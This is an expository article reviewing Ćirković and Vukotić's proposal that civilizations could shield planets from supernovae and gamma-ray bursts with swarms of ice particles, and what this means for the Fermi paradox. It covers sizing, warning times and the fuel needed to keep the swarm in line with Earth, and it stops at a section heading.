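# Ćirković and Vukotić on shielding civilizations from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and what it means for the Fermi paradox

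## How could exploding stars explain why we see no other civilizations?

The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of other civilizations, even though the Galaxy is old enough to have given them plenty of time to spread. One proposed answer is that exploding stars repeatedly destroyed complex life on many planets at once. After each reset, the evolution of intelligence had to start over, and until recently no planet had a quiet period long enough to complete it. Milan Ćirković and Branislav Vukotić, two astronomers in Belgrade, have done much to develop this idea. In *Long-Term Prospects* (2016), they argue that a civilization slightly more advanced than ours could protect its planet from such explosions with a cloud of ice particles. Their proposal fills a gap in the reset idea that had been open since 1999.

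### A hundred million years against ten billion

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch where everybody was. In 1999 James Annis worked through the arithmetic behind the question in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and has, very roughly, a star every light-year. A ship moving as fast as Earth orbits the Sun would take 10,000 years to get from one star to the next, or ten years at a tenth of the speed of light. Annis assumed 1,000 years per step, which gives a new colony time to settle in before it sends out ships. Crossing the Galaxy in 100,000 steps would then take 100 million years. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old, so one civilization could have crossed it a hundred times.

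Annis cites other estimates of the crossing time, from 50 million to a billion years, and Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, uses one million to 100 million years. Even if crossing took a billion years, civilizations would have had about ten times that long to do it, so their absence would still need explaining.

The problem is worse because some planets are much older than others, which would give any civilizations on them a head start. Ćirković cites calculations by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver and colleagues in which Earth-like planets began to form more than 9 billion years ago and have a median age of 6.4 billion years, about 1.9 billion more than Earth's. Civilizations on half of these planets would therefore have had a head start on us long enough to cross the galaxy at least nineteen times at Annis's pace.

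So an answer has to explain what kept a great many planets from producing civilizations we could see for billions of years. Nuclear self-destruction could do that only if civilizations everywhere independently made the same mistake, so Ćirković prefers causes that act on many planets together. A large natural catastrophe could be such a cause, and explanations that rely on one are called neocatastrophic.

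### What an explosion does to a planet

A supernova is the explosion of a massive star at the end of its life, or of a white dwarf (the dense remnant of a smaller star) in a close double star. A gamma-ray burst is a narrow, seconds-long beam of high-energy photons from a collapsing massive star or from merging neutron stars. Ćirković and Vukotić add the flares of magnetars, which are neutron stars with extreme magnetic fields, and treat all three as cosmic explosions.

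According to Annis, a burst and a supernova release comparable amounts of energy. Most of the supernova's energy leaves as neutrinos, which pass through a planet almost without effect, and its light takes days to escape the fireball. A burst releases its photons within seconds, which makes it dangerous from much farther away. *Are Local Group Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxies the First Safe Planet-hosting Environments?* (2025) assumes a lethal distance, within which an explosion could cause a mass extinction, of 14 parsecs for a massive star's supernova and 1,000 parsecs for a burst with a beam 10 degrees wide (a parsec is about 3.26 light-years). With those figures, the burst endangers about 1,400 times the volume that the supernova does, even though its beam misses most of the sky.

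The supernova figure may be a little low. Thomas and Yelland (2023), in *Terrestrial Effects of Nearby Supernovae*, argue that supernovae are dangerous out to at least 20 parsecs, instead of the usual 8 to 10. Star counts in *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025) suggest that 2 to 2.5 massive stars explode that close to Earth every billion years. Supernovae may well have harmed individual planets at different times, but they are poor candidates for something that affects much of the Galaxy at once.

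In both cases the atmosphere absorbs nearly all the gamma rays, which split nitrogen molecules on the way down. The freed nitrogen atoms react with oxygen to make nitric oxide, and nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and nitrogen dioxide. Further reactions turn the nitrogen dioxide back into nitric oxide, so one molecule of nitric oxide can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone normally absorbs much of the ultraviolet light from the planet's sun. With less ozone, more of this light reaches the surface, where it does most of the damage for years after the explosion has faded.

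In 2005, *Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth*, by Thomas, Melott and colleagues, used a NASA model of the atmosphere to estimate the effects of a burst on Earth. Its standard case was the nearest burst that one would expect to have pointed at Earth in the last billion years. This burst lasted ten seconds, was about 2 kiloparsecs away, and had a fluence (the total radiation energy received per unit area) of 100 kilojoules per square metre. Sunlight delivers that much energy to the top of the atmosphere in a little over a minute, yet ozone in the model fell by up to 38 percent averaged over the globe, and by up to 74 percent in places. A global loss of at least 10 percent lasted for about seven years. Ultraviolet damage to DNA reached 16 times the normal global average, well above the level that kills phytoplankton, the drifting organisms that feed much of the sea. The length of the burst made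 little difference, and because winds mix the upper atmosphere, the side of the planet facing away from the burst was affected too.

*Could a Kilonova Kill* (2023) uses the same threshold for a mass extinction, 100 kilojoules per square metre. Cosmic rays, which are fast charged particles, mostly protons, might add to the harm, though Ćirković and Vukotić call their importance controversial. Researchers also dispute whether any of this amounts to a reset. In *Earth's atmosphere protects the biosphere from nearby supernovae*, Christoudias, Kirkby and colleagues find that a nearby supernova's gamma rays have only a small effect. In *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026) conclude that bursts probably do little to resolve the paradox.

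### Annis's model

Annis began with a count. Astronomers were seeing about 300 gamma-ray bursts a year, or 300 million in a million years, from an observable universe that he took to hold about a billion galaxies. That works out at one burst per galaxy every 3 million years or so. But this is an average over cosmic history, and there are good reasons to think the rate has fallen. If bursts come from colliding neutron stars, for instance, their number should follow the formation of new stars, which peaked some 10 billion years ago. Annis described the fall with an exponential:

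r(t) = r(0) exp(−t/τ)

Here r(t) is the rate of bursts in a galaxy at time t, r(0) is the initial rate, and τ is the time it takes the rate to fall to about 37 percent of its earlier value. He chose 2.5 billion years as a plausible value for τ and took the present to be t = 15 billion years. The known average rate determines r(0), and the formula then gives a present rate of one burst every 220 million years. Recalculating from the same inputs gives about 200 million years, which is close enough. Ten billion years ago, the interval was perhaps 3 million years.

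Annis next estimated how long intelligence takes to evolve. He counted only the time land animals need, because he assumed that a burst kills most life on land but leaves simpler life to carry on. Dinosaurs did not evolve intelligence in 200 million years, and Annis suspected that their brains were the obstacle, since birds and mammals have about ten times the brain mass of a reptile or dinosaur of the same weight. He allowed about 100 million years for evolution to produce sufficiently complex animals and another 100 million for intelligence to arise among them. The total, about 200 million years, is the least certain number in the model. It rests on one planet's history, and Annis rejected the more obvious choice, the 400 million years that life has been on land, as an overestimate.

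Still, Annis's two numbers nearly match. If both are right, no planet could get through the 200 million years it needed to produce intelligence while bursts came every few million years, but many can now that the average gap is about that long. Annis compared the change to water freezing, since a process that was impossible everywhere becomes possible everywhere within a short time. His phase-transition hypothesis is that resets have only recently become rare enough for intelligence to arise in many places at about the same time. Civilizations would then have had only the time since the last burst, around a hundred million years, to arise and spread, rather than the age of the Galaxy. On this view, the others have not had time to reach us, but they will fill the Galaxy in another hundred million years.

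If bursts strike at random, Annis's figures imply that a planet today has about a 2 in 5 chance of going 200 million years without one. The chance was about 1 in 11 two and a half billion years ago, and about 1 in 600 five billion years ago. But the early Galaxy had many more gaps between bursts, and any of them could by chance have been long enough. Adding up those chances, we would expect about one sufficiently long gap to have opened more than 2.5 billion years ago. Annis did not make this estimate, and it is a problem for his explanation, because a civilization born in such a gap would have had time to cross the Galaxy more than twenty times. He would need to add that no planet then had land animals from which a civilization could evolve, or that our galaxy is somewhat unusual.

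He acknowledged the other weak point openly, writing that he would "explicitly assume that gamma-ray bursts are lethal" throughout the Galaxy, by some mechanism such as ozone loss. He estimated that a burst at the Galactic centre would produce a flash a tenth as strong as sunlight, lasting a few seconds. Over ten seconds, such a flash would deliver little more than 1 kilojoule per square metre, about a hundredth of the fluence that later work treats as lethal.

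### A billion simulated stars

Ćirković and Vukotić generalized the model. They defined a global regulation mechanism as any process that repeatedly resets life across much of the Galaxy and becomes rarer with time. Gamma-ray bursts were their leading candidate, but they allowed for others, such as climate changes when a planetary system crosses a spiral arm. They also dropped the requirement that every burst kill life everywhere. In *On the Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (Vukotić and Ćirković, 2007), each burst has a probability Q of resetting a given planet. Q covers both the chance that the planet lies within the burst's reach and the chance that the damage is severe enough to divert evolution from the path to intelligence.

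In 2008 Ćirković and Vukotić ran a fuller simulation, with a billion stars in a Galactic disk 10 billion years old. They took the planets' ages from Lineweaver's work and let the burst rate fall exponentially. For each planet, the program drew the time intelligence would need to arise if nothing interfered, from 10^8 to 10^11 years, with equal weight for each factor of ten. A third of the planets would therefore need less than a billion years. Without interference, civilizations would fill such a Galaxy early, and the Fermi paradox would be at its most severe.

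At low Q, intelligence appears gradually, on planets with a broad range of ages. As Q rises, planets that need several billion quiet years to produce intelligence never get them. The number of inhabited planets also grows in jumps separated by long plateaus, because the same bursts have reset many of them at once. At high Q, few planets older than Earth have produced intelligence, and almost none that are much older. Earth's age, which was not an input, is near the most likely value.

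Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, used the same kind of simulation to challenge astrophysicist Brandon Carter's argument that intelligence must be rare. Carter treated the pace of evolution as independent of astrophysical processes, but resets shared by many planets make it depend on them.

The simulation shows that resets can explain why we see no other civilizations if Q is high, but it can't show that Q is high, because Q is an input. A calculation by John Scalo and Craig Wheeler gave some support for a high Q at the time. It found that a burst would be lethal to complex cells out to 14 kiloparsecs, far enough to cover most of the Galaxy's habitable region. With a reach of 1 kiloparsec and a narrow beam, Q would be tiny. Ćirković and Vukotić also used τ = 5 billion years, twice Annis's value. With that value in Annis's formula and his other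 inputs unchanged, the present interval between bursts shrinks from about 200 million years to about 19 million, a tenth of the time his land animals need. The phase transition was appealing because these two timescales matched, but the match depends heavily on a value of τ that Annis had picked as plausible. A Q below 1 reduces the problem, because some planets then escape each burst, but the two timescales still don't match.

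Ćirković and Vukotić list predictions that would count against their idea if they proved false. Astronomers should never find the remains of a civilization much older than ours in this Galaxy or in similar ones nearby, and any civilization they do find should be about our age. Simple life should be common. On Earth, the risk of extinction should have declined over time, and most large extinctions should coincide with bombardments by radiation. A record of these bombardments may survive on the Moon's surface, which erodes very little. Finding the remains of a single much older civilization would be enough to refute the idea. Continued silence is much weaker evidence for it, since we would also expect silence if we were alone, so the lunar record looks like the better test.

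### The missing threshold

Civilizations can fill the Galaxy only if some of them survive the next burst. Annis assumed they could, writing that bursts are "not likely to be lethal to an advanced civilization". In *Cosmic Irony* (2003), Ćirković used the term "immunity level" for the stage of technology at which a civilization can survive the events that reset life elsewhere. He reasoned that bursts in other galaxies must be destroying complex life every day, including intelligent beings who have not reached that level. In 2007, he and Vukotić wrote that species arising between two extinctions would make themselves immune, presumably by technological means, but they did not specify which.

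Ćirković and Vukotić came closest to addressing this question in their 2008 paper. They noted that the time a civilization needs to become immune should be added to the time it needs to evolve, but declined to estimate how long immunity would take. They guessed that it would be short by astronomical standards and linked it to expansion into space, because a humanity confined to Earth would have practically no chance of lasting a hundred million years. By 2009, Ćirković was listing immunity to natural hazards among the properties of an advanced civilization, which made it part of the definition.

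In 2016 Ćirković and Vukotić conceded that "the regulation mechanism needs a cut-off or threshold" and that they needed to give at least a vague argument that civilizations could reach one. They found only one earlier discussion of the subject, Mark Leggett's 2006 costed plan for reducing global risks. Leggett recommended deep underground shelters against gamma-ray bursts and added that a space shield for the whole Earth might be feasible within 10,000 years. Ćirković and Vukotić thought he was broadly right but far too pessimistic about the date.

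## What shield did Ćirković and Vukotić propose?

Ćirković and Vukotić wanted to show that at least one method of protection could work, and did not claim to have found the best one. They took their standard from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who wrote in 1895, of hypotheses he could not prove, that "it suffices that this explanation is not impossible". A more advanced civilization would presumably find something better than ice. This limited aim makes the proposal hard to refute, because it isn't enough to show that the shield would be clumsy or expensive.

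### Is there anywhere quiet to live?

A civilization would have less need of a shield if it could count on living somewhere without explosions. Ćirković and Vukotić test whether it could, using a simulation by Vukotić, Steinhauser and colleagues (2016), in *Grandeur in this view of life*, which follows an isolated galaxy like ours for 10 billion years. Massive stars die young, close to where they formed, so places with rapid star formation also have the most explosions. The simulation divides the galaxy's disc into squares 100 parsecs on a side. A square counts as friendly to life if stars are no more crowded and form no faster there than around the Sun.

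The program could not follow single stars, so it used particles that each represent 50,000 solar masses of stars. Some particles spent more than 90 percent of their time in unfriendly squares, and most of these probably belong to the galaxy's crowded centre. Among the others with enough heavy elements for rocky planets, only about 1 in 400 spent more than 90 percent of their lives in friendly squares, and none of those was over 7 billion years old. A star of the Sun's age, at the Sun's distance from the centre, most likely spent about half its life in friendly squares.

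Ćirković and Vukotić reanalysed the data using star formation alone and concluded that no part of any spiral galaxy is safe in the long run. The simulation is too coarse to show that. It contains no individual explosions, and a supernova is dangerous only within about 20 parsecs, a fifth of the width of one grid square. "Unfriendly" means more active than the Sun's neighbourhood, which is still short of lethal. Vukotić and colleagues also found that the quietest places were far out in the disc, about 16 kiloparsecs from the centre, so some regions are safer than others. The star counts mentioned earlier are better evidence, at least for our own surroundings. They imply about two dangerous supernovae every billion years, so a civilization that means to stay here that long should expect to need protection.

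Ćirković and Vukotić suggest that researchers had neglected such protection partly because cosmic explosions have no small, frequent versions to learn from. Asteroid impacts can cause mass extinctions, but they also come in milder forms, such as the air burst over Chelyabinsk in 2013. Volcanologists can likewise study ordinary eruptions. The nearest equivalent for cosmic explosions is a magnetar flare, such as the one that reached Earth in December 2004.

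### Humanity+ and humanity++

Ćirković and Vukotić consider two kinds of civilization that might build a shield. Humanity+ still lives and works mostly on its home planet but has begun to use the moons, asteroids and comets of its planetary system. It has made no revolutionary breakthroughs in physics or propulsion. Humanity++ can travel between stars and carry out engineering on an interstellar scale. For instance, it could surround a star with structures that capture its light, and some of these structures would resist most of the radiation from an explosion without any special shield.

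On the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they use, humanity+ is somewhere above Type 1 (roughly, the energy available on a planet) and humanity++ is at Type 2 (the whole output of a star) or beyond. Humanity was at about 0.72 in 2012. Ćirković and Vukotić would not guess how long humanity++ might take, but they thought humanity+ could emerge within several decades to a century, barring a global war or other catastrophe.

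That explains why they thought 10,000 years was far too long to wait for a space shield. Leggett (2006) had mentioned that figure only in passing, in *An indicative costed plan for the mitigation of global risks*, without a design to support it. The plan covered ten threats, including a massive pulse of cosmic rays, and the estimated cost of responding to all of them was about $67 trillion, or 2.2 percent of gross world product a year over several decades.

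### At the star, underground, or in between

Suppose astronomers learn that a star several parsecs away will become a supernova, or that one several kiloparsecs away will produce a gamma-ray burst aimed at Earth. A civilization could try to stop the explosion, take shelter at home, or put a shield between itself and the star.

To stop the explosion, engineers would first have to reach the star. In Alastair Reynolds's novel *House of Suns*, which the paper cites, they enclose a dying star completely. A less extreme method would be to remove some of the star's matter. A star's lifetime varies roughly as the inverse cube of its mass, so a star that lost half its mass would last about eight times as long. But the most massive stars live for only one to ten million years, so engineers would have to start early in the star's life and remove a huge amount of matter, which only humanity++ could attempt.

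Settlers on the Moon might go underground during a solar storm, which lasts a few days. The gamma rays from a burst would last less than 100 seconds, but Ćirković and Vukotić expect the cosmic rays to keep coming for months or even years. They also estimate that the flux would drop below 1 percent of its incoming value only at a depth of about 3 kilometres. Keeping a large population that deep for so long would be impractical.

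The research they cite for the depth makes sheltering look somewhat easier than this. Cosmic rays that hit the atmosphere produce muons, particles that can penetrate deep rock. Marinho, Paulucci and Galante (2014), in *Propagation and energy deposition of cosmic rays' muons on terrestrial environments*, simulated muons from very energetic protons and found that the first 100 metres of crust stop about nine-tenths of the muons, while the rest thin out slowly until about 3.5 kilometres. Dar, Laor and Shaviv, in *Life Extinctions By Cosmic Ray Jets*, considered a jet of cosmic rays from merging neutron stars a kiloparsec away. It would deliver to the surface about 100 times the muons needed to kill half the people exposed. They expected it to last between a day and two months and to be lethal to a depth of hundreds of metres. Some people, though not most of the population, could probably stay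 in a deep mine until it ended.

A stronger objection is that underground shelters would not protect the ozone layer, and damage to it would harm life on the surface. By then humanity+ would also have stations, mines and perhaps habitats in space, and many of them could not move behind a planet in time.

Even so, a civilization might survive the loss of its ozone. Commenters on Centauri Dreams' *Risk Mitigation for Advanced Civilizations* (2016), a blog post about the paper, pointed out that a few inches of soil would stop the radiation from most explosions, and that people could cope with the extra ultraviolet light by using sunblock and window shades if they did not depend too much on the surface for food. This seems right, and it matters for the reset explanation, which requires the civilization to survive but not its forests and plankton. A civilization that also wanted to protect those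 could use a shield in space.

### How much ice it would take

Gamma rays have no fixed range in a material. Each centimetre removes the same fraction of the photons that are left, so the intensity falls exponentially:

I = I₀ exp(−μx)

I₀ is the intensity that arrives, I is the intensity that remains after x centimetres, and μ is the linear attenuation coefficient, which depends on the material and the photon energy. According to the paper, most of the radiation from cosmic explosions has photon energies between 0.1 and 1 MeV (million electronvolts). At 1 MeV, μ is 0.77 per centimetre for lead, 0.12 for granite and 0.071 for ice. Ice is the weakest absorber of the three, but it is plentiful in the outer Solar System.

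If the shield may let through a fraction ε of the photons, the thickness it needs is

x = −ln ε / μ

For ε = 0.1, or a tenth, −ln ε is 2.30. Dividing by 0.071 gives 32 centimetres of ice.

The shield also has to be wide enough. Radiation from a star parsecs away arrives in practically parallel rays, so the shield casts a shadow as wide as itself, however far from Earth it stands. Ćirković and Vukotić chose a shield with twice Earth's radius, about 12,700 kilometres, which would also protect satellites in low orbits. Treat it as a flat disc of radius R_sh and thickness x, and its volume is πR_sh²x. An icy body of radius R has a volume of (4/3)πR³. Setting the two equal gives the size of the body that the builders must break up:

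R = (¾ R_sh² x)^(1/3)

With the numbers above, R is 34 kilometres. The paper does not give a mass, but this much ice comes to about 1.7 × 10^17 kilograms. The same calculation gives the following results for rock and for lower-energy photons, again for a shield of two Earth radii that lets a tenth of the photons through.

| Material | Photon energy | Thickness | Radius of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
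| Ice | 0.1 MeV | 13 cm | 25 km |
| Ice | 1 MeV | 32 cm | 34 km |
| Rock | 0.1 MeV | 6 cm | 19 km |
| Rock | 1 MeV | 19 cm | 29 km |

A rocky body could be smaller but not lighter, because a kilogram of rock stops about as many of these photons as a kilogram of ice.

The body's radius grows only as the cube root of the amount of ice needed, so greater protection would require only a moderately larger body. Letting through only a hundredth of the photons would take twice as much ice, but the radius would increase by only a quarter, to 43 kilometres. A shield extending to geostationary orbit, at 6.6 Earth radii, would take eleven times the original amount of ice, from a body 76 kilometres in radius, and many objects in the outer Solar System are at least that big.

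The ice shield would weigh more than a billion times as much as the shield Lingam and Loeb (2017) proposed in *Impact and mitigation strategy for future solar flares* to protect Earth from solar storms. Theirs is a loop of copper wire, as wide as the planet, placed between Earth and the Sun. It would weigh about 100,000 tons, and they estimated that lifting it into space would cost around $100 billion. Such a loop couldn't replace the ice, because its magnetic field would deflect charged particles but not gamma rays. It helps a great deal that the ice would already be in space, but the shield would still be a very large project for a civilization that has only begun to use its planetary system.

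### Building the swarm

Astronomers would first watch the threatening star for a long time. Once they knew when it would explode, engineers would pick an icy body, with others in reserve, and shift its orbit to bring it to the building site. There they would break it up, spread the fragments into a swarm and move the swarm into line between Earth and the star. After the star exploded, they could disperse the swarm or store it for the next explosion.

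The particles don't need to touch, because the shielding depends on the total amount of ice along each photon's path. If the swarm were 1,000 kilometres deep, ice would fill only about three ten-millionths of it. The builders could adjust the spacing if the particles scattered too much radiation, or if ice boiling off them pushed the swarm out of place. Collisions with stray objects would also do less harm to a swarm than to a solid shield.

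The builders would control the ice particles by charging them with a beam of ions or electrons and then moving them with electric fields. They would also scatter smart dust among the particles, tiny devices that monitor conditions in the swarm and help steer it. The idea comes from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible*. Carbon is a promising material for these devices, and the same icy body might supply it. Sunlight pressure could help hold the swarm together. Radiation would wear the particles away and some would escape, so the swarm would need fresh ice from time to time.

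This is the least detailed part of the design. Ćirković and Vukotić admit they can't say much about the swarm's structure, and they don't calculate the charges, fields or power it would need. Particles with the same charge repel one another, so charging the ice would make it easier to move but harder to keep together. Moving the ice into place could also be slow. They suggest that small swarms, at most tens of kilometres across, could come together within years even if the particles moved at a millimetre per second, but at that speed a particle would take 400 years to travel from the centre of the planetary shield to its edge. At a metre per second, it would take five months.

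They would build the swarm in the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Ice and carbon are abundant there, gravity is weak, and the cold keeps the ice from evaporating. Closer to the Sun, industry might already have used the best material, and a planet-sized cloud of debris would be a hazard to other objects nearby.

Distance also helps with scattered radiation. Under the coefficient μ, a photon counts as stopped even if the ice only deflects it, and many deflected photons continue in a new direction. If the shield were close to Earth, some would still hit the planet, but from the Kuiper Belt nearly all would miss. But a distant shield needs more fuel to stay in line with the moving Earth.

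### Looking for someone else's shield

If other civilizations build such shields, astronomers might be able to see one. Ćirković and Vukotić list four signs. The first is a planet-sized object with about a hundred-millionth of Earth's mass, on a path that gravity alone can't explain. The second is an odd optical appearance: polarized light, a temperature that doesn't fit the object's distance from its star, and signs of water. The swarm would also block much more infrared than visible light if it crossed in front of its star. The third is small bodies breaking up without a collision. The fourth is unusual activity in a planetary system within a few tens of parsecs of a star that is about to explode.

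That last sign looks the most useful, because astronomers would know where to look and few natural processes would produce anything similar. The others are easier to confuse with dust or comets. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *‘Shielding Swarms’ & SETI Observables* (2016) asked whether a swarm might explain Boyajian's Star, which dims irregularly and by large amounts. Vidal, Fields and colleagues write in *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) that the cause is almost certainly dust.

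Lingam and Loeb cited the swarm as one of several shields that astronomers might detect. They suggested that a shield and its planet would dim their star in a distinctive pattern if they passed in front of each other while crossing it, and thought the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to detect this pattern. However, they were describing a shield close to the planet, between it and its star. A swarm in the outer system, facing some other star, would rarely pass between its own star and any given observer.

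Since then the idea has attracted little attention. Vidal and colleagues review many possible signs of technology, including sunshades for planets, artificial debris discs and irregular structures that dim a star. They cite six other works by Ćirković but not the 2016 paper. Nobody appears to have searched for a shielding swarm, although the searches for strange dimming that Vidal and colleagues describe could find one by accident.

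In *Persistence of Technosignatures* (2019), Ćirković, Vukotić and Stojanović later recommended searching for structures that outlast their builders. They divided the time a structure lasts by the lifetime of the civilization that made it. The ratio is 1.65 for the Great Pyramid so far and perhaps 1,000 for a shell around a star. They expected less than 1 for radio beacons, which need power and maintenance. A swarm of charged ice also needs constant control and would probably drift apart soon after its builders stopped looking after it, which is a reason to look for other things first.

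## Could the shield be in place in time, and would it stop enough?

Gamma rays travel at the speed of light, so no signal from an explosion can reach Earth before they do. One participant in *Gamma-ray shielding against bursters* (2016), a forum thread started by stevebowers, noted that anyone who sees the star blow up is already too late. The builders must therefore know the date of the explosion in advance and keep the swarm between Earth and the star until the radiation has passed.

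### How much warning astronomers can give

Ćirković and Vukotić call prediction an absolutely essential precondition. The builders need to know when the star will explode, how strong the explosion will be and whether most of its radiation will head towards Earth. A yes or no is enough for strength and direction, but not for the date. They concede that the best simulations of the time could not predict the date, but they see no obstacle in principle to doing so.

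These dates are still uncertain even for a star as closely studied as Betelgeuse, a red supergiant roughly 200 parsecs away, too far to harm Earth. According to *Betelgeuse, the Prototypical Red Supergiant* (2025), one study puts it in its carbon-burning stage, with less than about 300 years left before it explodes, while other work has it still burning helium. *Betelgeuse, Betelgeuse, Betelgeuse, Betel-buddy?* (2025) traces the disagreement to different explanations of the star's 2,100-day cycle. If the cycle is the star's basic pulsation, Betelgeuse must be large enough to have reached carbon burning. If an orbiting companion causes it, as recent work favours, the star has about 100,000 years left.

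Watching the surface more closely would not settle such cases. Ekström and Georgy (2025), in *Stellar evolution through the Red Supergiant phase*, estimate that a massive star has only about 1,000 years left once carbon burning begins, but its outer layers take at least 100,000 years to respond to changes in the core. The star therefore looks much the same throughout its last thousand years. Some stars do flare up shortly before they explode. *Nearby Supernova Science in the Era of High Cadence, Deep Time Domain* (2026) reports outbursts in the three months before perhaps half of supernovae of one type, in which the debris runs into dense gas around the star. But astronomers have seen such an outburst before only one normal supernova of the most common type.

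Neutrinos are more useful because they come straight from the core. Saito, Eizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an early warning method incorporating pre-supernova neutrino light curves*, tested a combined alarm from two Japanese detectors, KamLAND and Super-Kamiokande. For a star of 15 solar masses 150 parsecs away, the alarm would come up to 14.7 hours before the core collapsed, with no more than one false alarm a century. That assumes the more favourable of two possible orderings of the neutrino masses; with the other, the warning would be 2.8 to 4.8 hours. *Comprehensive neutrino light curves and spectra* (2026) cites estimates that some detectors could give days of warning for Betelgeuse. According to *Upgrade of Super-Kamiokande with Gadolinium* (2025), nobody had detected neutrinos from a star about to explode as of late 2025.

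A star 20 parsecs away, close enough to be dangerous, would send Earth 56 times as many neutrinos as the star that Saito and colleagues modelled. But the alarm relies mainly on silicon burning, which starts only about eight days before collapse. A swarm would take at least several months to build, even if its particles moved at a metre per second. A longer warning would require detectors sensitive enough to pick up the fainter neutrinos from earlier stages. Since a carbon-burning core loses most of its energy as neutrinos, such detectors could in principle show that a star had entered its last thousand years.

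This would be much harder for a gamma-ray burst from a collapsing star, because bursts are dangerous from much farther away. At 2 kiloparsecs, the neutrino signal would be nearly 180 times weaker than at 150 parsecs. The builders would also need to know which way the narrow beam would point.

For bursts from merging neutron stars, the usual warning today is about 10 seconds, and it narrows the source only to about 100 square degrees of sky, according to *Early warning for lensed gravitational wave counterparts from time delays* (2025). The planned Einstein Telescope should give minutes to hours of warning, according to *The Science of the Einstein Telescope* (2025). *Probing Compact Binary Coalescences in the Decihertz GW Band with IndIGO-D* (2026) describes a proposed instrument that could locate a merger to within 21 square degrees a month ahead, and *Binary Neutron Stars from the Moon*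 (2025) finds that a detector on the Moon could do far better.

These figures are mostly for mergers in distant galaxies, which are harmless. A dangerous merger would have to happen in our own Galaxy, and astronomers could predict its date much earlier. Two orbiting neutron stars lose energy to gravitational waves at a predictable rate, so astronomers can calculate from their present orbit when they will merge. Seto (2019), in *Possibility of a coordinated signaling scheme in the Galaxy and SETI experiments*, calculated that such a pair orbits about once every ten minutes when it is 60,000 years from merging. LISA, a space-based gravitational-wave detector due for launch around 2035, could detect it from 10 kiloparsecs away. Ten years of data, with radio observations of a pulsar in the pair, would give the distance to within about 0.2 percent and the time left until the merger even more precisely.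 For a merger 60,000 years away, the error in the date would be less than 120 years, and it would shrink as the merger approached. The radio data would also show how the orbit is tilted, and hence roughly where the jets would point.

Astronomers have not yet found a suitable pair, according to Seto's *Hybrid Strategy for Coordinated Interstellar Signaling* (2025). They may not find one soon, because the detection rates in *Gaia neutron stars* (2026) imply only one merger in our Galaxy every 45,000 to 1.5 million years.

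Ćirković and Vukotić compare prediction with weather forecasting, which is unreliable in local detail but good enough to prepare for hurricanes. However, forecasters can watch a hurricane for days and test their methods on many storms, whereas nobody can watch gamma rays approach, and nearby explosions are too rare to practise on. Neutron-star mergers are more like eclipses, another of the paper's examples, because astronomers can calculate the orbits that lead to both. Ćirković and Vukotić conclude that prediction is the easiest condition to satisfy. That is probably right for mergers, but not yet for collapsing stars, whose supernovae are the more frequent nearby danger.

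### Keeping up with Earth

Uncertainty about the date also makes the shield harder to operate, because it has to stay between Earth and the star for longer. Earth moves around the Sun at 30 kilometres per second. The shield is twice as wide as Earth, so if it is at rest relative to the Sun and the threatening star is directly above Earth's orbital plane, Earth can travel about 12,700 kilometres while completely in its shadow. That takes seven minutes, which is long enough for a gamma-ray burst if astronomers know the arrival time to within a few minutes, but a supernova's gamma rays keep coming for months.

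To cover Earth for longer, the shield would have to copy Earth's motion. Ćirković and Vukotić concede that this takes more fuel from far away, but they leave the question of how much for later work. If the shield were 40 times as far away as the Sun, in the Kuiper Belt's range of distances, the Sun's gravity would do almost nothing to keep it moving in a circle the size of Earth's orbit. As a rough estimate, its engines would have to change its velocity by about 187 kilometres per second every year. For a star in Earth's orbital plane, the shield would only need to move from side to side, and the figure would be about 119.

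This is an enormous demand on a shield that weighs 1.7 × 10^17 kilograms. Even with an exhaust speed of 50 kilometres per second, which is high for an ion engine, the shield would use about 40 times its own mass in propellant each year. Pushing the ice alone would take nearly 150 times the power Earth receives from the Sun. The paper nonetheless concludes that shielding swarms are "inexpensive to build, move, deploy", which is wrong for a swarm that follows Earth from the Kuiper Belt.

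A closer shield would need far less propulsion to stay in place. At about seven times the Moon's distance, in the direction of the same star above the orbital plane, it would need a velocity change of roughly 5 kilometres per second a year, or 0.4 kilometres per second for a month's wait. Even at that distance, fewer than one scattered photon in 100,000 would hit the planet. Ice would evaporate in the stronger sunlight, so the builders would have to use rock and accept a vast cloud of debris near Earth.

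If they preferred to keep the shield at the Kuiper Belt's distance and knew the date to within a day, they could instead lay out a long strip of ice and let Earth pass behind it. Earth travels 2.6 million kilometres in a day, so the strip would need about 130 times as much ice as the original shield. A body 170 kilometres in radius would supply it. Engineers could plausibly solve the alignment problem for a burst with a well-known date, but it may be beyond humanity+ for a supernova that lasts months or whose date is uncertain by years.

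### Leaving the swarm in storage

Ćirković and Vukotić suggest that a civilization could store the swarm between explosions. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, studied what happens when nobody maintains a vast swarm of satellites orbiting a star. Once their guidance fails, the satellites start to collide, and each collision produces fragments that can destroy more of them. The average time before a satellite is hit is roughly the orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. For a swarm on randomly tilted orbits that completely surrounds a Sun-like star at Earth's distance, that is a year or less. The whole swarm can break up even faster, because the number of fragments keeps growing.

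Ice particles travelling together would collide much more gently. If they were a centimetre in radius and filled a swarm 1,000 kilometres deep, each would travel about 10 kilometres between collisions. That takes three hours at a metre per second, or four months at a millimetre per second. At such speeds, particles would mostly bounce or stick instead of shattering, so an unattended swarm would be more likely to clump and drift apart than to break down into dust. Ćirković and Vukotić even suggest using slow collisions to produce new material.

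A shield built far in advance would not be ready when needed. Dangerous supernovae happen about twice every billion years, and Lacki finds that most swarms would not last long on cosmic timescales without active maintenance. It would make more sense to keep a suitable icy body intact and break it up when an explosion was due.

### What gets through the ice

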